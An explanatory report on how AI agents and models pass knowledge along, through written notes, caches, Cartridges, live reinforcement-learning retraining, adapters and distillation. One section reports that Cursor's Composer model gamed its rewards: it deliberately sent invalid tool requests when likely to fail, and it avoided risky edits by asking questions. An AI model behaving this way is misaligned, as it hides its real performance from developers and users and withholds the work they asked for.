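Agents can exchange information on a much larger scale than in these experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But these totals don't show how much each agent learned from the others. The controlled tests used simulated users or a handful of separate collections of notes, with none of the legal barriers between real customers.

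Li and colleagues did vary the number of contributors. As it rose from two to four to eight, one agent's average accuracy on 60 GAIA questions rose from 40.4% to 47.2% to 55.0%. Each contributor brought notes on 20 practice questions, so total experience also quadrupled, and a single agent might have done as well after the same amount of practice. Still, eight agents working at once can gather that experience much faster than one.

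None of these tests shows gains that compound over many generations of notes. VitaBench comes closest, because the shared store grew as the agents worked, but Hu and colleagues report only averages over each run and emptied the store before the next. Li and colleagues had agents attempt the same 165 questions three times, updating their notes after each answer. The share of questions solved at least once rose from 56.4% to 67.9% to 74.6%, but that figure can't fall, and repeated attempts would probably have raised it even without notes.

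The homing-pigeon study had a control that is missing here, a group with just as much practice but no newcomers. The equivalent experiment for AI agents would repeatedly start new instances with only their predecessors' notes and compare them with agents that had made just as many attempts using only their own notes.

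## Knowledge a model has but cannot write down

A note can pass on only what its writer can put into words, so it may leave out a coding agent's skill at telling real test failures from spurious ones.

Knowledge like this is called tacit. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't explain how they do it. Even scientists who publish their methods may leave out something important. Western laboratories struggled for years to reproduce a Russian team's measurements on sapphire and began to doubt them. They came to trust the measurements only after working alongside the Russians.

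The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied that episode, thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, 2010, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides it into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge people could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body and brain. The cyclist can't explain it, but scientists could in principle work it out. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the unwritten rules of using a language, belongs to a society, and nobody knows how to make it explicit.

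### Why a note might leave out the skill

The coding agent might fail to write down its skill with test failures for several reasons.

Perhaps nobody has asked the right question. The agent may have been rerunning tests that depend on the network and investigating the rest, without mentioning this rule. If so, its knowledge is like Collins's relational kind, and a model that reviewed the session could probably write a good note about the rule.

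It might also be possible to write the skill down, but the description would be too long to be useful. The skill could consist of hundreds of small regularities, such as an error message that matters in one part of the code but not in another. Even with a complete and accurate list, the next agent would have to find the right entry every time a test failed.

Or the agent may have no access to how it makes the judgement. It can always produce an explanation, but this may be a plausible account of how programmers judge test failures rather than a description of the agent's own computation. This resembles somatic knowledge, and an outside observer might still discover how the agent makes the judgement.

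One loose counterpart to collective knowledge is a team's shared sense of which failures it will accept before a release. An agent could describe this, but the description would go out of date as the team changed.

If a model learned a skill during a session, an operator can avoid all of these difficulties by giving another copy the full transcript. This passes on the skill even if neither copy could describe it, but the transcript might fill most of the new copy's context window. If training put the skill into the weights instead, the equivalent of the transcript is the training data, which is often far too large for any context window.

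### Measuring what notes transmit

One could measure how much of a skill survives being written down with the following test:

1. Give an untrained copy of a model a set of test tasks and record its score.
2. Train another copy on similar tasks, then record its score on the test tasks.
3. Have the trained copy write the best notes it can.
4. Give those notes to a fresh untrained copy and record its score.

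The share of the skill that the notes transmit is

(score with notes − untrained score) / (trained score − untrained score).

For example, suppose the untrained copy solves 40% of the tasks, the trained copy 80%, and the copy with notes 55%. Training added 40 percentage points and the notes added 15, which is 37.5% of the gain from training.

Variations on the test could show why the rest was lost. If the score rises when researchers question the trained copy more skilfully, the copy could have stated some of the missing knowledge but didn't. If it rises when they allow longer notes, the original notes were too short. If neither helps, the trained copy may be unable to access what it knows, or the reader may be unable to apply what is in the notes. Researchers could check the second possibility by giving the reader the trained copy's training examples directly.

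The test also needs a control, in which an untrained copy writes notes of the same length. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, even notes that had the good and bad examples swapped improved a model's programming, so some notes help whether or not they contain real knowledge. The test set should also be large, because if each score came from a different 100 tasks, the 15-point gain in the example would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

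The experiments with shared notes provide only part of this measurement. They don't include a copy trained on the same experience, so they can't show how much knowledge there was to pass on.

### Whether models can describe themselves

There is some evidence that models have access to what they have learned, without which asking them for notes would be pointless. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained on the same data, so they seem to have had information about themselves that the data didn't contain. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed as well. Betley, Bao and colleagues go further in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), arguing that language models are aware of behaviours they have learned.

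This kind of self-knowledge might not produce useful notes, though. The coding agent might correctly predict that it would rerun a certain failed test without being able to say what made the failure look spurious. Similarly, people can predict that they'll recognise a friend's face, but that prediction wouldn't help a stranger find the friend in a crowd.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

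AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess system, is an extreme case because it has no language at all. It learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Researchers can still put some of its knowledge into words. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its internal activity corresponded to many human chess concepts, although it was not trained on any human games.

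Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lacked. They compared the network's internal activity during the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with its activity during inferior lines. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

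*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activity for the chosen line and *z*⁻ the activity for an inferior one. In other words, the concept had to be at least as strongly present in the play that AlphaZero preferred. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

They then checked whether each concept was teachable, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. This student picked the final version's favourite move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version's choices on some of the positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. On the concepts that remained, a short course of training took the student to a level that would otherwise have required 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training through self-play. One version of a network had passed a skill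 to another without any words. (The method is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs.)

Schut and colleagues removed concepts that also appeared in human games, then taught some of the rest to four grandmasters. They didn't describe the concepts in words, because they found it hard to label them without oversimplifying. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

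| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so AlphaZero's score is 100% by definition. By the formula above, the examples transmitted about 29% of the difference between the players' initial score and AlphaZero's. However, the examples weren't written notes, and some of the world's best chess players took the place of the untrained copy.

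That figure is very rough. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. All four received the lesson, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved from practice alone. They may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. But the scores may miss some learning. According to the 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but rejected it.

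One of the puzzles shows why a note would have been a poor substitute. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king exposed, which made it possible for White to sacrifice the queen later. "Provoke a weakness before you settle the bishop" would be an accurate note, but strong players already know that idea. They lacked the ability to recognise a position where it leads to something so unusual. The coding agent's skill may be similar, since "investigate real failures and rerun spurious ones" is good advice that doesn't help anyone tell the two kinds of failure apart.

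### When text works better than training

Training doesn't always teach a model more than text can, though the notes test assumes it does. A model trained on the statement "B's mother is A" may be unable to answer "Who is A's son?", a failure known as the reversal curse. It can usually answer when the statement is in its context window.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared learning from context with learning from fine-tuning in Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. In one experiment, the training documents gave the names of fictional celebrities followed by their descriptions. The researchers then gave the model a description and tested whether it preferred the right name to three wrong ones. With all the documents in its context window, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning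 on them, it was almost always wrong, because it favoured names it had seen after descriptions during training.

Text had a smaller advantage in other experiments. It still beat fine-tuning at reversing comparisons between made-up things ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), but it hardly helped when the model had to work out everything about a category from a single fact.

This suggests another way knowledge can become hard to write down. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the coding agent's model on a sentence saying that the payment library drops large requests. The model might complete that sentence perfectly but not recall the defect when someone asks why large orders are disappearing. It might leave the defect out of its notes for the same reason.

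Lampinen and colleagues found a remedy that uses both kinds of learning. They had a model read the training documents in context and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model did as well as one with the documents in context, and often better. It could apparently use the knowledge more flexibly because another model had already written down what followed from it.

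Most of these tests were about facts. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues also taught the model an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. The model again learned better from context, especially when there were few examples.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence from tests with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. Fine-tuning was better than in-context learning at recognising new strings like those in the examples, and the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. In-context learning also depended more on which symbols the strings contained, even when the rules were the same.

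These results may be compatible. Answering a reversed question means drawing a conclusion from a fact, which a model does well when the fact is in its context. Recognising strings means learning a pattern from many examples, which is closer to judging test failures. So a note may be the better way to pass on knowledge of the payment defect, and training the better way to pass on the skill of judging test failures.

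### Passing on caches instead of words

Some channels carry numbers a model computes internally, rather than words or changes to its weights. When a language model reads a text, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token. The model uses these to produce later tokens, so the computer keeps them in memory in a KV cache.

Another copy of the same model can load this cache and continue from there. This saves the copy from processing the text but gives it no extra knowledge, because it would have computed the same numbers itself.

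A cache can, however, preserve what a model learned from a text after the text is gone. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 63.4% when it kept the examples and 58.4% when it never saw them. The question's part of the cache therefore preserved about 79% of the examples' benefit, though it was useful only for that question.

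Different models can't use each other's caches directly, because the numbers in them have different meanings. Fu and colleagues trained a small network, called a fuser, to translate one model's cache and add it to another's. Both models process the same question, and their weights stay fixed. The fuser has to match up the two models' tokens and layers, and it works only for the pair it was trained on.

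In the main tests, the receiving model was Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards. The table gives its average score on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the other model.

| What the receiving model had | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Only the question | 37.0% |
| Only the question, after ordinary fine-tuning on the fuser's training data | 41.5% |
| A written analysis from the other model | 42.6% |
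| A cache from a second copy of itself | 46.4% |
| A cache from the other model | 48.0% |

The cache beat the written analysis by 5.4 percentage points here, and by 4.2 and 3.1 points with two other partners. It was also about two and a half times as fast on average, mainly because there was no wait for the other model to write.

The accuracy gain is weaker evidence for richer communication than it first appears. A second copy of the same model, reading the same question, has no knowledge that the first lacks, but its cache still produced 9.5 of the 11 points gained over having only the question. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from adding and training the fuser, and perhaps 1.5 points came from the other model's different knowledge. The tests also didn't involve a discovery that only one of the models had made, which is what a population of agents would need to share.

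### Trained prefixes and Cartridges

A developer can also train a cache directly. In prefix-tuning, the model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the keys and values of imaginary tokens placed before the user's message. These keys and values don't have to correspond to any sentence, so a trained prefix could in principle carry knowledge that nobody can write down.

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, used this method to compress long documents. Their first attempt, training the cache to predict the document's text, produced a cache that could recite the document but was poor at answering questions about it. They got much better results with a procedure they call self-study:

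1. A program divides the document into short sections.
2. The model reads one section at a time and makes up questions and answers about it.
3. Training adjusts the cache until the model, without the document, gives nearly the same probabilities for each next word as it did with the section in front of it.

On average, the resulting cache, or Cartridge, matched the quality of having the document in the context window while using 38.6 times less memory. A server handling many users with different documents could produce text about 26 times as fast. The gain over text is thus mostly in memory and speed, but a Cartridge can also be made from a document too long for the window. Llama-8B, which can read 128,000 tokens at once, learned to translate from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a Cartridge made from a textbook of 484,000 tokens. It translated clearly better than with only the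 first part of the book in its window.

Cartridges also did less damage to the model's other abilities than LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. As the researchers made the LoRA version larger, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With Cartridges of similar sizes, it fell only to 54.3%. Two Cartridges trained separately on different companies' annual reports also worked together, without further training, on questions that required both reports.

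A Cartridge could let the coding agent pass on a skill that is too long to state. A company could make one from the records of many debugging sessions and load it into every new instance. It is uncertain whether this would work, because Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Cartridges on questions about documents, not on skills picked up through practice. Making a Cartridge would also be slower than writing a note, since training one for Llama-8B took about half an hour on eight high-end processors. A Cartridge fits only the model it was trained for, so the company would need new ones after an upgrade, whereas a new model can read old notes. Staff also can't check a Cartridge for mistakes by reading it.

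*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that caches can't be the long-term solution. Deployed models encounter a lot of tacit knowledge about the organisations they work for, and the essay objects that a cache that grows with every user doesn't scale. People compress what they learn, which helps them generalise, and the essay concludes that AI systems will have to put their experience back into the weights. Cartridges weaken the objection about growth, since training compresses a long text into a cache of fixed size. But a company with thousands of agents would need many Cartridges, and each agent would still have to load the right ones, whereas knowledge in the weights is available to every instance without being selected.

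## Retraining a model on its deployment experience

A developer can put a discovery into the weights by collecting records of the model's work and training on them. This takes longer than writing a note, and many discoveries are probably lost in the process.

### From a session log to new weights

Suppose the coding agent's search for the missing orders left a log of 200,000 tokens. Several things have to happen before that log can change what other instances do:

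1. The product records the user's requests, the agent's actions, the output of programs and what the user did afterwards. The customer's contract has to allow this.
2. A program filters the logs, removing private details, duplicates and sessions too broken to be useful.
3. The developer converts what remains into something a training program can use.
4. The training program adjusts the weights.
5. The developer tests the new checkpoint against the old one.
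6. If the new checkpoint passes, the developer releases it, and new sessions start with the changed weights.

The developer has several options at the third step. It can train the next model to imitate a text record of the agent's successful actions. It can use the user's reaction as a reward, so that training makes the agent's behaviour more or less likely. Or an engineer can turn the episode into a practice task, with the code as it was before the repair and a test that fails until large payments go through.

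Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, also uses feedback in this last, indirect way. In *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a talk published by AI Engineer, Cursor's Lee Robinson said the company sorts users' complaints by the weakness they reveal. Its engineers then write tests and harder training problems that target those weaknesses. A user's experience can thus affect the next model even if the log never becomes training data.

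### Cursor's five-hour loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more direct route, which Cursor uses for Composer, its own coding model. The company releases a checkpoint, records how users respond to it and turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through automatic tests, including CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the company's own engineering work. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint and repeats the process.

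The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. They go to people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

Speed also improves training. Rewards are most informative when the data comes from the model being trained (on-policy data), because they then apply to what that model actually does. After a few updates, old logs contain the behaviour of a different model. Training on them is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

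Jackson and colleagues also avoid having to simulate users, because they train with real ones. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning for Composer 2 took place in environments that imitated real Cursor sessions. A company can imitate a computer quite accurately by running the same software, but imitating the person giving the instructions is much harder.

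Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and they waited 10.3% less time for responses. These gains are modest and hard to interpret, because the researchers don't give the original rates, the number of users, a margin of error, or the number of retraining cycles between versions. Still, the tests involved ordinary users doing their own work, which is rare in studies of continual learning.

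Retraining is slower than adding to a memory store, but it spreads knowledge much more widely, because a new checkpoint goes to everyone who uses the model through Auto, not just to one customer's agents.

### Two ways Composer exploited its rewards

A model trained on rewards often finds ways to get them without doing what its developers wanted, which is called reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of this from the live loop.

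Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and it sometimes sends an invalid tool request. At first, Cursor discarded sessions with invalid requests. Composer learned to send an invalid request on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping these sessions and treating them as bad examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the code it edited, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Asking is often right, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing, and the rate of edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

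This second exploit also casts some doubt on the A/B results. When a model avoids risky edits, a larger share of its edits will survive, even if its coding hasn't improved. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the 2.28% gain came before or after the fix.

They argue that reward hacking is harder in live training than in simulations because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. This is only partly convincing. Users' annoyance can't correct the model if the filter throws out the sessions where it occurred, and Cursor caught the decline in edits by watching a graph. Users help only to the extent that the reward captures their reactions. When it doesn't, retraining can spread a bad habit to everyone within hours, just as it can a useful skill.

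Frequent releases also leave little time for testing. Cursor can run automatic tests on every checkpoint, but outside testers can't spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave if a new one replaces it the same afternoon.

### Whether the loop still runs

Cursor's models, owner and product name have changed since it described the loop. On 8 July, it removed its documentation for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), and added a page for Grok 4.5, a larger model it had trained with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Cursor said at the time that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August. In November, the product became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

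Neither the purchase announcement nor the account of training in Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7* mentions real-time RL. The latter describes a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. Robinson's mid-2026 talk shows that Cursor was still comparing checkpoints on live users and using the results for the next round of training, but it could do that without a five-hour cycle. The loop worked on Composer 1.5, but there is no public confirmation that it still runs.

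Longer tasks may have made the original schedule less practical in any case. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expected future agents to work in the background for hours before a user looked at the result. Each reaction would then be a better sign of whether the whole job had succeeded, but reactions would be fewer and come later.

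### The gap between major releases

Most providers update a model's weights far less often than Cursor does. Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were 73 days apart, and those of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were 60 days apart. About 350 of Cursor's cycles would fit into the first gap and 290 into the second.

A discovery may take longer to reach users than the gap between releases, because developers stop adding training data some time before each release. Suppose a company releases a model every 60 days and stops collecting data 30 days before each release. A discovery made just before the cutoff reaches users in 30 days, but one made just after it takes about 90 days because it has to go into the following release.

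A new model can also improve without learning anything from deployment. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes that model's stronger foundation to better training methods and a longer training run on selected model-generated data and high-quality engineering data. Grok 4.5 also wrote example solutions for the new model, which SpaceXAI filtered with automatic checks. None of this requires new user logs, so better scores don't show that the new model has learned what earlier instances discovered.

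According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data that recorded how developers and agents worked together. Many of those sessions must have involved other models, so Grok 4.5 was trained partly on other models' deployment experience.

A company can keep logs even when it discards the weights trained on them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the model starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Composer 2 did. If Cursor did restart from Kimi, Composer 2.5 did not automatically inherit what training had added to Composer 2's weights. Cursor would have had to teach the new model those things again, from the old logs or by having it imitate the old model. A lineage can lose knowledge at such a restart, much as an instance does at the end of a session.

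### Why one log entry rarely teaches a fact

A training run that includes the agent's log may leave the next checkpoint none the wiser about the payment defect.

One reason is that the log is a tiny part of the data. If a cycle uses two billion tokens, a 200,000-token session is one ten-thousandth of the total, and the sentence about the payment library is only a very small part of that session.

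A reward also contains very little information. If it only records whether the user was satisfied, it carries at most one bit, which isn't enough to identify the step that made the difference. Reinforcement learning then makes everything the agent did in a successful session slightly more likely, including its wrong turns. Useless steps occur in failures as often as in successes, so the effect on them averages out, but only over many sessions.

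In simulated training, developers can reduce this noise by having the model try the same task several times. For Composer 2, Cursor compared each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If two of four attempts earn 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.5, so the successful attempts get an advantage of +0.5 and the failures get −0.5. This cancels out the difficulty of the task. But a real user normally makes a request only once, so when the agent fails, it is hard to tell whether it made a mistake or the task was impossible.

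Jackson and colleagues report that they need large batches to see any progress, and a calculation shows why. Suppose users keep an agent's edit 80% of the time when it only reruns a failed test, and 82% of the time when it first checks the error message. A developer needs about 3,000 sessions of each kind for that two-point difference to be twice its standard error. Agents deal with failed tests constantly, so the developer of a popular product could collect those sessions in a day. Collecting 3,000 sessions about one bug in one payment library might take years, and the bug would probably be fixed by then.

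So live reinforcement learning suits the coding agent's skill with test failures much better than it suits the payment defect.

It is less certain how much new ability rewards can add. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, its average score should rise while its best score over many attempts stays about the same. Cursor found that both rose during Composer 2's training, which suggests that the model also learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. But that training used simulated sessions, and Cursor hasn't published the same comparison for the live loop.

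Developers can make the signal more precise by adding text to it. Composer 2.5's training included a method for long sessions, where one bad step hardly affects the final reward. For example, the agent might call a tool that doesn't exist, get an error and go on to finish the job. The method inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives a higher probability to a valid tool. Training then shifts the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards those it gives with the hint, for that step only. This is a form of distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student. A hint could in principle name the payment library, but somebody would first have to notice the defect and decide it was worth a hint.

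Training on text avoids the problem of sparse rewards, but because of the reversal curse and similar failures, stating a fact in one sentence isn't enough. The training data for the payment defect would need to include the sentence "the library drops large requests" along with examples of a customer asking why big orders vanish, an engineer choosing between libraries, and a test suite that passes because all its payments are small. The developer has to write these variations or have a model write them, as Lampinen and colleagues did.

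SEAL, a system that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2025, automates this work. Given a new passage, the model writes its own study material, such as a list of the passage's implications, and fine-tunes on it. It then answers questions without the passage in view. Its score serves as the reward for the study material, so over many passages the model learns to write material that improves its answers. This makes better use of each text, but it didn't solve continual learning, because the model got worse at questions about earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

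### How new training overwrites old knowledge

A network with just two weights is enough to show how this happens. Its output is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs. Suppose it has learned to give 2 for the input (1, 1), using weights of 1 and 1. Now a developer wants it to give 3 for the input (1, 0). It currently gives 1.

Training adjusts each weight according to how changing it affects the error on the new example. The second input is 0, so *w*₂ has no effect on the error and stays the same. Training raises *w*₁ from 1 to 3, which makes the new answer right. But the old answer also depends on *w*₁, so it goes from 2 to 4.

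| Training data | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Old example (should be 2) | New example (should be 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old example | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then only the new example | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Then both examples | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The last row shows that the network had room for both answers. It forgot the old one because nothing in the new training data penalised the change. A large language model has billions of weights rather than two, but each also contributes to many outputs. Training on payment libraries will therefore change some weights that the model uses for other tasks, and nothing penalises the resulting errors unless the training data also covers those tasks.

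### Replaying old data

The third row of the table is an example of replay, in which developers mix old training data with the new. Transformer lists replay among the standard workarounds at AI companies.

Replay takes extra computing time, since part of every run goes to things the model already knows. The developer also needs suitable old data. A company that builds on someone else's open model often doesn't have the original training data, so it has to use similar text and hope that it covers the same abilities. Replay also protects only what it includes. If nobody thinks to include Welsh poetry, the model's Welsh poetry may get worse, and tests that also omit it won't detect the decline.

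### Low-rank adapters

LoRA, the most popular kind of adapter, leaves the original weights alone and adds two narrow matrices. A language model contains many large square tables of weights. If *W* is one of them, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million of its numbers. LoRA instead computes with

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, but it depends on only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers. That is less than 1% of the original.

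The number 16 is the adapter's rank. *A* first reduces every input to 16 numbers, and the adapter's effect depends only on those. This limits how complicated a change the adapter can make. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can alter a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

A model can forget even when its original weights are fixed, because the adapter acts on every input and can spoil old answers as well as supply new ones. In Lin and colleagues' test, LoRA prevented only a small part of the forgetting. The developer can always restore the old behaviour by removing the adapter, but this also removes the new knowledge.

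Because adapters are small and removable, they suit knowledge that only some instances should have. A provider could train one on a single company's sessions and load it for that company's agents, while all customers share the same base model. Google already lets business customers adapt Gemini models this way. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, though they don't say whether these would use adapters.

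### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues' own method, sparse memory fine-tuning, aims to find weights that training can change without affecting much else. It needs a model with a large built-in table of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. To teach the model a new fact, a program looks for the slots that the fact uses heavily but ordinary text rarely uses, and training changes only those slots.

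In the two-weight example, this is like adding a third weight that is active only for the new input. Setting it to 2 raises the new answer from 1 to 3 and leaves the old answer unchanged. Real slots overlap somewhat, and Lin and colleagues still measured a loss of 11%.

A loss of that size is large for a product that would learn every day, since a fleet of agents might produce as many new facts in an hour as the whole test contained. Ordinary language models don't have such a table, so a developer would have to build it in. A trivia fact may also fit in a few slots better than a skill does. Judging test failures draws on the model's general knowledge of programming, and there may be no small set of weights used almost entirely for that skill.

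### Weights that change at different speeds

Google researchers have proposed models whose weights are meant to change. The online essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two of these designs. Titans, from the end of 2024, attaches a small memory network to a language model. During use, the memory network adjusts its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model's weights stay fixed.

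Nested Learning (2025) extends this idea to most of the model. In an ordinary language model, the part that looks back over the context responds to every new token, and the remaining weights never change after training. Hope, a design built to test Nested Learning, has a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Fast blocks update after a short stretch of text and slow blocks after a longer one. The fast blocks can learn something new without immediately changing what the slow blocks store.

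In the most relevant experiment, the researchers replaced some of the fixed parts of a Llama model with eight billion weights with such blocks, then trained it on another 15 billion tokens. They then had it learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material, one after the other. A model that learned only from its context lost much of the first language when it learned the second. The model with blocks that updated at three different speeds kept almost all of the first language.

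Specialists have been cautious about this. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He pointed out that people still have to give the model neatly prepared data. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, doubted that his results were enough to solve the problem. The largest version of Hope had 1.3 billion weights, and nobody showed that it could learn new skills in real work.

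The systems from 2026 come closer to deployment, but each leaves out part of the problem. Fan and colleagues' model edited its own weights, but every session began again from the original ones. Cursor's loop accumulated changes and ran with real users, but Jackson and colleagues give no measure of forgetting. They say only that the company doesn't release a checkpoint with significant regressions. This is a partial remedy, since the company can discard a bad update and try again five hours later.

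A model that changes its weights during use would also be expensive to serve, because users could no longer share one set of weights. In Hope, nearly all the weights can change during a session. The essay therefore predicts that the first practical uses will be updates that a provider computes separately and then shares among many users, which is roughly what Cursor did.

Such a model would not share its discoveries automatically either. If the coding agent ran on Hope, its weights might hold both its knowledge of the payment defect and its skill with test failures by the end of the session. Another agent would get them only if the operator copied the changed weights. But that agent's own weights would have changed in a different way, and overwriting them would erase whatever it had learned.

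## Distillation: teaching one model with another's outputs

Distillation passes on a model's behaviour without copying its weights. One model, the teacher, produces outputs, and a developer trains another model, the student, to imitate them. The student can be smaller than the teacher or have a different design. It also keeps much of what it learned before, though it may forget some of it, as with any further training.

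### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token it could produce next. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of option *i*, and the sum runs over all the options. *T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even.

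Suppose a test has failed and the coding agent has three options. (A real agent builds its actions token by token, but three options are enough to show the arithmetic.)

| Option | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the error message | 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Run the test again | 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Delete the test | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

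The session log would probably show only that the agent read the error message. The probabilities would also show that rerunning the test was a plausible second choice, well ahead of deleting it. Over thousands of failed tests, the probabilities would capture much of the agent's skill at judging failures without anyone having to describe it.

Training reduces a loss, which measures how far the student is from the teacher:

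*L* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for an option and *q*ᵢ the student's, both at the same temperature. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

The higher temperature changes how strongly training corrects some errors relative to others. It adds no information, since both columns come from the same scores. Suppose the student's score for one option is too low by 2.3. At temperature 1, training corrects that error about 33 times as strongly for reading the message as for deleting the test. At temperature 4, it corrects the error only about twice as strongly.

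Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced this use of temperature and called the method distillation. They pointed out that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers show how it generalises. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. They also found that adding a second, lightly weighted loss for the correct answer helped.

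"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" first tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at temperature 20, it made 74 errors.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student learned to treat 3 as a very unlikely answer, but after the researchers corrected this bias, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They used the test itself to choose the size of the correction, which inflates the result somewhat. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

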